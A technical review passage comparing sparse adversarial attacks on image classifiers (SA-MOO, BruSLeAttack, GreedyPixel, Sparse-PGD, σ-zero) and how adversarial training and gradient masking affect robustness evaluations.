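Sparse-RS uses the whole pixel budget even when fewer pixels would be enough. *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) addresses this with SA-MOO, a score-based attack that first tries to fool the model and then reduces the perturbation.

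SA-MOO adds −1, 0 or 1 to each colour channel of a selected pixel, while keeping the result within the valid range. A 0 leaves the channel unchanged, and a pixel with three zeros no longer counts towards the l0 distance. The attack compares candidates by three rules:

- A candidate that fools the model beats one that does not.
- If both fool the model, the one with the smaller l2 distance wins.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

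The attack keeps two candidates and produces new ones by exchanging pixels between them and by making random swaps like those in Sparse-RS. Williams and Li found that removing the exchange made no difference. Without it, the attack is close to Sparse-RS with a different acceptance rule.

That rule removes whole pixels slowly. Each channel of a newly drawn pixel has a 30% chance of staying unchanged, so all three stay unchanged only 2.7% of the time. This may explain why, on ImageNet, the attack usually ends not far below its initial budget of 150 pixels. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on a normally trained ResNet-50, limited to 5,000 queries.

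| Attack | Access | Success rate | Mean pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | scores | 97.6% | 131 |
| Sparse-RS, adapted | scores | 96.9% | 134 |
| SAPF | gradients | 92.7% | 4,734 |
| Homotopy | gradients | 86.4% | 906 |
| GreedyFool | gradients | 41.2% | 1,721 |

SA-MOO was far sparser than the three white-box attacks, but those attacks are weak references for a pixel budget. Croce and colleagues had tested SAPF with 50 channel values, and its robust error on ResNet was 18.0% on 100 images, while the network misclassified 22.2% of the full 500 images without an attack. Williams and Li did not include PGD_0 in their comparison. Their adapted Sparse-RS, which also allows unchanged channels and uses the new acceptance rule, came within one percentage point and four pixels of SA-MOO on this network.

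### BruSLeAttack and GreedyPixel

In 2024, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe introduced BruSLeAttack, a score-based attack. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search for sparse perturbations through Bayesian optimisation. Such methods use the results of earlier queries to estimate which choices are most promising, and favour those in later queries. Sparse-RS, by contrast, draws new pixels uniformly, regardless of how often a position has failed.

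Wang and colleagues compared BruSLeAttack with their own attack, GreedyPixel, which uses a surrogate model to decide which pixels to try first. The attacker needs full access to the surrogate but not to the target. GreedyPixel computes one gradient on the surrogate and sorts the pixels by gradient magnitude. For each pixel in that order, it tests the eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colour channels and keeps the best one if it lowers the target model's margin. Each pixel therefore requires eight queries.

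BruSLeAttack and GreedyPixel could each make up to 20,000 queries and change each pixel by any amount. BruSLeAttack was limited to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues state no such limit for GreedyPixel, but dividing its mean number of queries by eight gives the average number of pixels it visited.

| Model | BruSLeAttack: success, mean queries | GreedyPixel: success, mean queries | Pixels GreedyPixel visited |
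|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.7%, 367 | 100%, 318 | 40 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.0%, 913 | 99.9%, 980 | 123 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 98.6%, 1,509 | 100%, 1,620 | 203 |
| VGG19-BN, ImageNet | 99.3%, 391 | 99.9%, 477 | 60 |

GreedyPixel leaves a pixel unchanged if none of the eight options helps, so these are upper estimates of how many pixels it changed. Wang and colleagues note that BruSLeAttack changed fewer pixels in the examples they show. GreedyPixel's slightly higher success rates probably came from changing more pixels, and they do not make it the stronger attack at 10 or 50.

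Wang and colleagues also claim that GreedyPixel approaches white-box performance. They tested this under an l-infinity bound of 4/255. The white-box references were APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes APGD. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded on every image. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded on every image, while GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% with a limit of 20,000 queries and 99.9% with a limit of 400,000. Because the l-infinity bound lets an attack change every pixel, the test does not show how close GreedyPixel comes to the best attack on a fixed number of pixels.

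One of their other experiments bears on how useful gradients are for choosing positions. On the same ResNet-50, with the same bound and 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel succeeded on 54.9% of images when it visited the pixels in random order. Sorting them by a surrogate's gradient raised this to 60.0%, and sorting them by the target model's own gradient raised it to 86.1%. The rest of the attack was the same, so the gradient clearly helped to select pixels. However, changes of 4/255 are small enough for a gradient to predict their effects fairly well, so the benefit may be smaller when a pixel can go from black to white.

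### The leading attack in 2026

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, calls BruSLeAttack the state-of-the-art score-based sparse attack and uses it to test defences at 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and at 100 and 300 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. At 50 pixels on a ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 98.0% of images, while Sparse-RS succeeded on 94.6% in Croce and colleagues' test. But BruSLeAttack had twice the query budget, and the images and trained networks differed, so the gap may not reflect a better search.

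Some newer score-based attacks address a different task. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) builds perturbations from thin coloured rectangles that cover roughly 1% or 2% of the image. At 1%, or about 500 pixels, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 92.8% of images within 10,000 queries. Sparse-RS achieved a similar rate with 50 scattered pixels. STROKE's advantage is speed. In a test at 2%, it took 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 0.77 for the patch version of Sparse-RS and 22.53 for IMPACT, an evolutionary patch attack.

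BruSLeAttack therefore appears to be the strongest attack that uses only scores and is limited to a fixed number of scattered pixels, though the evidence that it beats Sparse-RS is indirect. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Random Logit Scaling* compares it with a white-box attack at the same pixel budget, so the ImageNet test of Sparse-RS remains the stronger direct evidence on how score-based attacks compare with PGD_0.

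## Stronger gradient attacks that can serve as the reference

Croce and colleagues' results for PDPGD suggested that much of PGD_0's weakness comes from how it enforces the pixel budget. Two newer gradient attacks enforce sparsity differently, and both succeed on many images where PGD_0 fails. Sparse-PGD works at a fixed pixel budget, so it can replace PGD_0 directly. σ-zero searches for the smallest successful perturbation and counts changed channel values rather than pixels, so its results need some conversion before they can be compared with those of a pixel attack.

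### How Sparse-PGD separates positions from colours

PGD_0 stores one thing for each pixel, which is how far its colour has moved. That distance determines both the pixel's colour and its place in the support. Zhong and Liu, who published Sparse-PGD in 2024 with Yixiao Huang and extended it in 2025, store the two separately. They write the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m,

where p holds a colour change for every channel value, m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel in the support and a 0 for every other pixel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A pixel that leaves the support keeps its entry in p, so its colour is still there if it returns. PGD_0 would have reset it.

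Once the mask is fixed, each colour only has to stay within its valid range, as in an l-infinity attack. Sparse-PGD therefore updates the colours with the sign step of ordinary PGD:

p ← clip(p + α · sign(gₚ)).

Zhong and Liu set α to 0.25, so a channel value can cross its whole range in four steps.

The mask is harder to update because its entries can only be 0 or 1. Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a score, m̃, that can be any real number. It adjusts the scores by gradient ascent and puts the k pixels with the highest scores in the support:

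m̃ ← m̃ + β · g_m / ‖g_m‖₂.

A small change in a score rarely changes which pixels are in the top k, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Sparse-PGD ignores the top-k step when it computes the gradient and uses

g_m = ∇L · p · s′(m̃),

added up over a pixel's colour channels. Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and s′ is the slope of the sigmoid function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slope is 0.25 at a score of zero and shrinks towards zero for very high or low scores, which slows their growth. The sigmoid doesn't change the order of the scores.

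For a pixel outside the support, ∇L · p is a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the pixel changed to its stored colour. Sparse-PGD selects pixels by this estimated effect, summed over many iterations. An unchanged pixel no longer has to enter the support in a single step, and a changed pixel that has stopped affecting the loss is not kept in the support because of how far it has moved from its original colour.

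### One mask update on four pixels

In the earlier four-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), with a budget of k = 2, pixels 1 and 4 are in the support and both are now white. Zhong and Liu set β to 0.25 times the square root of the number of pixels, which gives 0.5 here.

| Pixel | Score | Stored change p | Gradient | Gradient × p | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
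| 2 | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.12 | 0.15 |

Pixel 2 replaces pixel 4. The stored change for pixel 2 would turn it black, and according to the gradient, this would raise the loss. At the same point, PGD_0 with η = 0.5 would have kept pixel 4. That pixel would still be 0.53 from its original value after the step, so its gain would be 0.28, compared with 0.05 for pixel 2.

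Sparse-PGD also avoids the cycle in the three-pixel example, where PGD_0 alternates between pixels 1 and 2 and never reaches the best choice, pixel 3. Suppose that every stored change is 1, all scores start at zero with pixel 1 in the support, and β is 1. The first update gives pixels 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0, 0.80 and 0.60, so pixel 2 replaces pixel 1. The second gives 0.85, 0.80 and 1.13, so pixel 3 replaces pixel 2. Pixel 3's score rises in both iterations, while pixels 1 and 2 gain only when they are outside the support. Later updates may remove pixel 3 again, but entering the support once can be enough because the attack stops as soon as the model errs.

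### Two ways to update the colours

The projected version of Sparse-PGD multiplies the colour gradient by the mask, so only the k pixels in the support change their stored colours. The other pixels' colours can become outdated, and such a pixel may look useless even though a different colour would work well.

The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by s(m̃) instead of the mask. Since s(m̃) is positive for every pixel, it has no effect once the attack takes the sign, and every stored colour moves unless it is already at its limit. In the four-pixel example, pixels 1 and 2 are at their limits. Both versions change pixel 4's stored value from 0.6 to 0.35, but only the unprojected version changes pixel 3's, from −0.4 to −0.15.

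Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at refining a support and the unprojected one as better at exploring. An unselected pixel's gradient is computed at its original colour, so it may point the wrong way once the pixel has changed a lot. They recommend running both versions.

### Starting again when the mask stalls

The mask changes only when the order of the scores changes. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the model still classifies the image correctly, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores but keeps the stored colours.

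This helps with pixels that work only in combination. Their scores never rise, so the attack can find them only by chance. On a 32 by 32 image with a budget of 20 pixels, at least one of ten PGD_0 restarts would include a particular pair about 0.4% of the time. Sparse-PGD runs for up to 10,000 iterations, enough for at most about 3,300 random supports. With that many, at least one would include the pair about 70% of the time, though the stored colours would also have to be suitable.

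### What each part contributes

Zhong and Liu added the parts one at a time and measured robust accuracy at 20 pixels on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD_0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate colours and mask | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
| With random reinitialisation | 18.1% |

Separating colours from positions weakened the attack until the scores gave it a good way to update the mask. The scores then reduced robust accuracy by 24.1 percentage points, and reinitialisation reduced it by another 15.8. The first row understates the strength of PGD_0 because it has no restarts. In the main test, PGD_0 used restarts and also tried targeted attacks, but robust accuracy on the same model was still 37.1%, about twice as high as under Sparse-PGD. This classifier was adversarially trained under an l1 bound, so each component's contribution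 may differ on a normally trained one.

Sparse-PGD is also much less sensitive to its settings than one would expect PGD_0 to be. When Zhong and Liu varied α by a factor of 16, robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 19.6%. Varying β by the same factor gave 18.1% to 21.0%, and waiting between 1 and 10 iterations before reinitialising gave 18.1% to 18.5%. This is useful in a reference attack because researchers who choose different settings should get similar results.

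They also report that adaptive step sizes, momentum and a loss based on the difference between class scores did not improve the attack. They give no figures, but the result suggests that PGD_0's cross-entropy loss was not its main weakness.

### Results on normally trained models

The table gives robust accuracies for normally trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes.

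| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, 15 pixels | CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | CIFAR-100, 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 40.6% | 25.3% | 17.5% | 20.1% |
| SAIF | 31.8% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| PGD_0 | 11.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CornerSearch | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

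At 20 pixels, PGD_0 looks almost as good as Sparse-PGD. At 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, it left about 1,150 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, while the projected version of Sparse-PGD left about 50. PGD_0 therefore failed on at least 1,100 images for which a successful 10-pixel attack exists. Lack of computation doesn't explain this, because Zhong and Liu gave PGD_0 15,000 iterations per image (five restarts of 300 iterations for each of ten attacks, one untargeted and nine targeted), while Sparse-PGD had at most 10,000.

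Sparse-PGD and the random search Sparse-RS did about equally well on these small images and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. On ImageNet-100, each attack left one of 500 images correctly classified when allowed to change 200 pixels. Sparse-PGD was much stronger on traffic signs resized to 224 by 224. When the attacks could change 600 pixels, robust accuracy was 18.0% under Sparse-RS and 0.3% under Sparse-PGD.

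Sparse-PGD's advantage was also large when the attacks ran for fewer than about 1,000 iterations. Comparing by iteration count favours Sparse-PGD, because each of its iterations needs a forward and a backward pass, while Sparse-RS needs only a forward pass.

The 2025 version of Sparse-PGD can also attack groups of pixels, with one mask entry for each row or patch. When the attacks could change a single row, Sparse-RS left 22.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.8% on ImageNet-100, while the projected version of Sparse-PGD left 1.0% and 5.2%. Croce and colleagues had seen the same pattern with patches and borders.

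PGD_0 has also lost its speed advantage. In Zhong and Liu's timing test, PGD_0 took 750 minutes to attack 1,000 images, while the projected version of Sparse-PGD took 42 minutes. PGD_0's extra iterations account for only a factor of 1.5, so much of the difference probably comes from the code.

SAIF, which inspired Sparse-PGD, also splits the perturbation into colours and a mask. SAIF updates both with the Frank-Wolfe method, which replaces the loss with a linear approximation, finds the permitted point where that approximation is best, and moves part of the way there. Sparse-PGD instead uses gradient ascent and adds reinitialisation. Zhong and Liu say that SAIF gets trapped in local optima. SAIF's results in the table are worse than PGD_0's at every budget, which agrees with their ablation finding that separating colours from positions is not enough to make a strong attack.

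### How σ-zero minimises the count

Instead of enforcing a budget, an attack can make the number of changes part of what it minimises. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, do this with a smooth substitute for the l0 count. The exact count has no useful gradient, because it stays the same whether a value has changed by 0.5 or by 0.01. They replace it with

Σᵢ xᵢ² / (xᵢ² + σ),

where xᵢ is the change to channel value i and σ is 0.001.

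| Change | Exact count | Smooth count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.474 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perturbation with these five changes has an exact count of 4 and a smooth count of 2.47. The smooth count is steepest at a change of about 0.018, where its slope is about 1,300 times the slope at 0.5. Minimising it therefore pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones, as a sparse attack requires.

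The quantity that σ-zero minimises is

max(f_y − max f_j, 0) + 1[correct] + (smooth count)/d,

where f_y is the correct class's score, max f_j is the highest wrong score, the bracket is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and d is the number of channel values. While the model is right, the first term drives the attack towards a mistake. Once the model is wrong, only the smooth count still has a gradient, so the attack reduces the changes. The last term is always below 1, so any image that fools the model has a lower total than any image that doesn't. This removes the need to tune a weight between the two goals for each image.

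### The adaptive threshold

The smooth count leaves many changes that are tiny but not zero, so after every gradient step, σ-zero sets any change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises by 0.01 times the step size if the current image fools the model, and falls by the same amount if it doesn't. The attack keeps the sparsest successful image from the run.

σ-zero divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry and begins with a step size of 1, which it gradually reduces. In the first step, the value with the steepest gradient can therefore move across its whole range, and any value with less than 30% of that gradient goes back to its original level.

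The number of changed values can rise and fall during the run, so a new value doesn't have to displace an old one as it does in PGD_0. The attack can first fool the model with too many changes and then remove some. As in PGD_0, small changes cannot build up over several steps, here because any change below the threshold returns to zero. But the threshold falls when the attack is failing, so smaller changes survive.

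An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows how much the threshold matters. The full attack changed a median of 20 channel values. With a fixed threshold it changed 21, and without gradient normalisation 46. With only the smooth count, it changed 3,064 of the 3,072 values. No test removed the smooth count but kept the threshold, so the ablation doesn't show how much the smooth count contributes. Cinà and colleagues label the model in this ablation as undefended, but the figures match those they report elsewhere for an l1-trained model.

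### FMN, PDPGD and ATOS

FMN, published by Maura Pintor and colleagues in 2021, is a minimum-norm attack for several distances, including l0. It shrinks its perturbation budget when the model misclassifies the current input and enlarges it otherwise. It needs no special starting point, and each gradient step takes little compute.

In PDPGD, also from 2021, Alexander Matyasko and Lap-Pui Chau replace the l0 penalty with substitutes such as the l1/2 penalty, which adds up the square roots of the sizes of the changes. A change of 0.01 then adds a tenth as much to the penalty as a change of 1, compared with a hundredth as much under l1. This discourages many tiny changes, but Cinà and colleagues point out that it does not set the smallest ones exactly to zero.

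On a normally trained WideResNet for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 iterations per attack, the median number of changed channel values was 27 for PDPGD, 7 for FMN and 5 for σ-zero. On a normally trained ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the medians were 12 for FMN and 5 for σ-zero. The older Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between classes, had a median of 7 but took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. These medians include images that the model misclassifies without an attack, which count as zero changes.

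A newer minimum-norm attack, ATOS, can count pixels directly. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a different smooth count. For each group of channel values, the penalty is

1 − exp(−Σ xᵢ² / (2σ²)),

where the sum runs over the group. Suppose σ is 0.1 and a pixel's channels change by 0.3, 0 and 0.4. With each channel as its own group, the penalty is 1.99, close to the two changed values. With all three channels in one group, it is almost exactly 1, for one changed pixel. Overlapping groups of neighbouring pixels encourage the attack to concentrate its changes in a few regions. ATOS also penalises the largest change, so it needs weights for both penalties.

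Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. We can infer little from this about how sparse the attack is, because a minimum-norm attack with no limit on the number of changes can nearly always succeed. σ-zero and FMN also reached 100% on the normally trained models without a limit. The grouping idea is still useful for a pixel reference. Applying the smooth count and threshold from σ-zero to whole pixels might make σ-zero a pixel attack too.

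### Comparing fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives its success rate at every budget. To compare a fixed-budget attack with it, one can run the fixed-budget attack at each budget of interest.

Converting a fixed-budget attack's results into minimum pixel counts requires finding the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) searches for this budget when it compares many gradient attacks under a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A binary search over 1,024 pixels takes about ten runs, so each run gets only about 100 gradient steps under this limit, while a minimum-norm attack can use 1,000 steps in one run. PGD_0 may therefore do worse in such a test than when it can use all its steps on one budget.

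Both attacks must also measure sparsity in the same unit, either channel values or pixels. Suppose one perturbation changes 6 channel values in 6 pixels and another changes 9 values in 3 pixels. Minimising channel values selects the first, even though it changes twice as many pixels. Recounting σ-zero's result in pixels is easy and gives a valid upper limit on the minimum number of pixels, but σ-zero doesn't minimise that count.

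The comparison in *σ-zero* measures budgets in channel values. The table gives success rates on the two normally trained models, and these rates include images that the models misclassify without an attack. The gradient attacks had 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues stopped σ-zero as soon as it met the budget, and they left PGD_0 out of the ImageNet test because it required too much computation.

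| Attack | CIFAR-10, 24 values | CIFAR-10, 50 values | ImageNet, 100 values | ImageNet, 150 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD_0 | 68.6% | 88.9% | not run | not run |
| Sparse-RS | 99.7% | 100% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 97.8% | 99.98% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 99.8% | 100% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| σ-zero | 99.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |

σ-zero was clearly ahead on ImageNet, and a longer run of 5,000 iterations didn't change that. At 100 values it then reached 100%, compared with 97.3% for the projected version of Sparse-PGD and 94.2% for Sparse-RS with 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS and the projected version of Sparse-PGD did slightly better than σ-zero at the tighter budget. Sparse-PGD was also quicker there, with an average of about 20 passes per image, while σ-zero needed about 220.

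The attacks' budgets may not be comparable. In their published forms, PGD_0 and Sparse-PGD choose whole pixels. The paper says that the attacks changed channel values independently, but it doesn't explain how it adapted these two. If Sparse-PGD could change all the channels of 100 pixels, it had a larger budget than σ-zero, which would make σ-zero's lead more impressive. If it could change only 33 whole pixels, it was at a disadvantage.

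For a black-box attack with a pixel budget, the projected version of Sparse-PGD is therefore the most direct replacement for PGD_0. Recounting σ-zero's results in pixels and keeping the better of the two attacks' results for each image can only make the reference stronger.

### AttackBench's empirical best

Keeping the best result for each image is also how AttackBench builds its standard of comparison. For every image, it takes the smallest successful perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. It then plots robust accuracy against perturbation size, both for this combined attack and for each individual attack. If A is the area under an individual attack's curve and A* is the area for the combined attack, the attack's optimality is

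(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the smallest size at which the combined attack fools the model on every image. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and two attacks find these counts.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
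| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Here ε₀ is 15, and the area under each curve is the average count, with counts capped at 15. This gives 7.75 for A, 8.5 for B and 7.5 for the combined attack. A's optimality is (15 − 7.75)/(15 − 7.5), or 96.7%, and B's is 86.7%. Neither reaches 100%, because each attack beats the other on some image.

These scores depend heavily on the hardest image. If image 4 needed 100 changes with either attack, A would score 99.6% and B 98.6%, even with the same counts on the other three images. So an optimality of 98% doesn't mean that an attack's counts are within 2% of the best ones.

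The table gives the l0 scores, averaged over five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Only one model in each group is undefended. The VFGA attack adds random noise to selected channel values.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| VFGA | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| PGD_0 | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| PDPGD | 39.3% | 53.6% |

FMN ranked second on both datasets, with 85.3% on CIFAR-10. PGD_0 fooled every model on every image when it could change enough values, so its low scores reflect how many changes it needed. PDPGD ranked surprisingly low given its strong results in Croce and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different models and settings.

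Settings can greatly change an attack's score. In the l1 test on CIFAR-10, one library's version of the attack APGD scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. The library's default of five random starts instead of one used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. AttackBench runs each attack with its default settings, so PGD_0's scores may also understate what it could do with better ones.

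No attack scored 100% in any category, so Cinà, Rony and colleagues conclude that combining attacks can improve an evaluation. But the combined result is only the best of the attacks they ran. The l0 test covered six implementations of σ-zero, FMN, VFGA, PGD_0 and PDPGD, but not Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS. In the separate CIFAR-10 test at 24 channel values, the projected version of Sparse-PGD succeeded on at least 62 images where σ-zero failed. Adding it to the l0 test could lower some of the best counts and therefore σ-zero's score. The two papers also share several authors, including Cinà, so an independent test of σ-zero against Sparse-PGD would be valuable.

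Even a much larger collection of attacks could miss the same sparse perturbation. Proving that an image's minimum is 3 pixels requires ruling out every change to 1 or 2 pixels. A 32 by 32 image with 256 levels per channel has about 17 billion possible changes to a single pixel. A computer that tests a million images per second could check these in about five hours, but checking every change to two pixels would take it more than four million years.

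## How defences change the comparison

Most of the classifiers in the comparisons so far had only ordinary training. A defence can change which attack is strongest, because it may block one search method without removing the adversarial examples. Adversarial training changes the model's weights and often hampers gradient attacks more than black-box ones. Other defences distort the scores that a query returns without changing the weights, which hampers only score-based attacks.

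### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches a model on attacked images. Zhong and Liu write its goal as

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, N is the number of training images and δᵢ is a permitted perturbation of image xᵢ. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images for a few iterations and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

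The formula assumes that the attack finds the maximum, but a real attack often fails to find it. Training then lowers the loss only on the images that the attack reaches. This loss can fall because the model classifies every permitted image correctly, or because training has reshaped the loss so that the attack no longer finds the images that fool the model, which is a form of gradient masking. The training loss may be equally low in both cases, so a different attack is needed to tell them apart.

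The trainer must also choose which perturbations to train against. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel, under an l-infinity bound, is not guaranteed to resist large changes to a few pixels.

### PGD_0 on the 2019 models

Croce and Hein attacked several adversarially trained MNIST classifiers, changing up to 15 pixels per image. The table gives the robust accuracies on 500 images.

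| Training | PGD_0 | CornerSearch | Pointwise | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.6% | 9.2% | 25.6% | 41.2% |
| l-infinity | 60.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 96.0% |
| l2 | 34.0% | 55.4% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| PGD_0 examples | 74.6% | 39.8% | 55.8% | 63.6% |

Under PGD_0, the l-infinity model withstands 15-pixel attacks on 300 of the 500 images. CornerSearch, which uses only scores, fooled it on every image, and Pointwise, which uses only labels, left just 8 images correctly classified. The l-infinity model also looks more robust under PGD_0 than the l2 model, which kept at least 34.0% accuracy under every attack tested.

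PGD_0 was the strongest attack on the normal and l2 models, so its failure on the l-infinity model isn't a general weakness on handwritten digits. This is a clear case of gradient masking, at least for PGD_0. It also shows that the phrase "better than white-box" can be misleading. Pointwise did much worse than PGD_0 on the normal model, but beat it by 58 percentage points on the l-infinity model because PGD_0 had become a weaker reference.

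Training under an l-infinity bound could plausibly produce such a result by making a network insensitive to small changes to black pixels. Suppose that changing one black pixel by u raises the loss by 2 · max(0, u − 0.3), and changing another raises it by 0.2u. At the original image, the gradient is 0 for the first pixel and 0.2 for the second, so PGD_0 with a budget of one pixel picks the second and raises the loss by 0.2. CornerSearch tries turning each pixel fully white and picks the first, which raises the loss by 1.4. Croce and Hein do not test this explanation, but it would account for the success of attacks that try large changes directly.

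The model in the last row was trained with PGD_0, run for 40 iterations on each batch with a budget of 20 pixels. PGD_0 was the weakest of the four attacks on that model. CornerSearch succeeded on at least 174 images that PGD_0 left correctly classified. SparseFool, which also uses gradients, did better than PGD_0 too, so the gradients were still useful. The model seems to have learned to resist the particular way PGD_0 uses them.

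CornerSearch, Pointwise and SparseFool all succeeded less often on this model than on the normally trained one, which suggests that the training had some effect. The lowest robust accuracy in the row is 39.8%, compared with 3.6% for normal training. Both figures are upper limits, so the true values could be lower.

On CIFAR-10 with 10 pixels, the gaps were smaller. Robust accuracy was 22.6% under PGD_0 and 10.8% under CornerSearch on the l-infinity model, 25.4% and 13.8% on the l2 model, and 54.8% and 46.0% on the model trained on PGD_0 examples. CornerSearch had also beaten PGD_0 on the normal CIFAR-10 model, by 2.2% to 7.0%. PGD_0 was therefore already missing successful perturbations without any defence, so CornerSearch's lead on the defended models is weak evidence of masking.

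Croce and Hein also trained models on σ-PGD examples, whose changes are hard to see. On CIFAR-10, the trained model's resistance to many subtle changes did not carry over to a few extreme ones. It kept 62.8% accuracy against σ-PGD with 100 pixels, but only 6.0% against PGD_0 with 10 pixels.

### When a better gradient attack reverses the result

Croce and colleagues found that their random search, Sparse-RS, was much more effective than PGD_0 against two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. With a budget of 24 pixels, Sparse-RS raised the robust error of an l2-trained network to 85.7%, compared with 68.7% for PGD_0. On an l1-trained network, Sparse-RS reached 81.0% and PGD_0 reached 72.7%.

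Newer gradient attacks did no better when the limit was 24 channel values. Sparse-RS reached 63.4% on the l2 network and 38.3% on the l1 network, while the best gradient attack, FMN, reached 52.9% and 28.2%. On normally trained ImageNet networks, the best gradient attack had been within about three points of Sparse-RS. By the rule that Carlini and colleagues recommend, such a large lead for a black-box attack suggests that the model masks its gradients.

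Zhong and Liu's later results suggest a different explanation, that the gradients were informative but PGD_0 used them poorly. They attacked what appears to be the same l1-trained network, this time with 20 pixels. PGD_0 left 39.8% robust accuracy and Sparse-RS left 25.0%, so the black-box attack was again ahead. But their own attack, Sparse-PGD, which also uses gradients but stores positions and colours separately, left only 17.9%.

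The table gives more of their results on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with attacks allowed to change up to 20 pixels. The l-infinity and l2 rows each show one of four models, and the l1 row shows one of two. Sparse-AutoAttack combines Sparse-RS with both versions of Sparse-PGD.

| Training | PGD_0 | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
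| l-infinity | 21.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| l2 | 17.2% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| l1 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| PGD_0 examples | 56.0% | 2.9% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| Sparse-PGD examples | 78.0% | 36.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 86.1% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images.

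On all six l2 and l1 models, the better version of Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS by 2.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Sparse-RS won on all four l-infinity models by 0.6 to 3.2 points, but only with enough queries. When both attacks ran for fewer than about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD was well ahead on these models too. Comparisons at 500 and 10,000 queries could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

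PGD_0 did worse than Sparse-RS on every model in the study, including the undefended one, so an evaluator can't use that result alone to tell which models have masking.

### Models that train on sparse attacks

The model that Zhong and Liu trained on PGD_0 examples shows the same pattern as the MNIST result, but more extreme. It classified 56.0% of the test images correctly under PGD_0 but only 2.9% under Sparse-RS. It looks much more robust than the l1-trained model under PGD_0, but its accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack is 2.4%, compared with 16.9% for the l1-trained model. Training with TRADES on PGD_0 examples gave a similar result, with an accuracy of 61.1% under PGD_0 and 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack.

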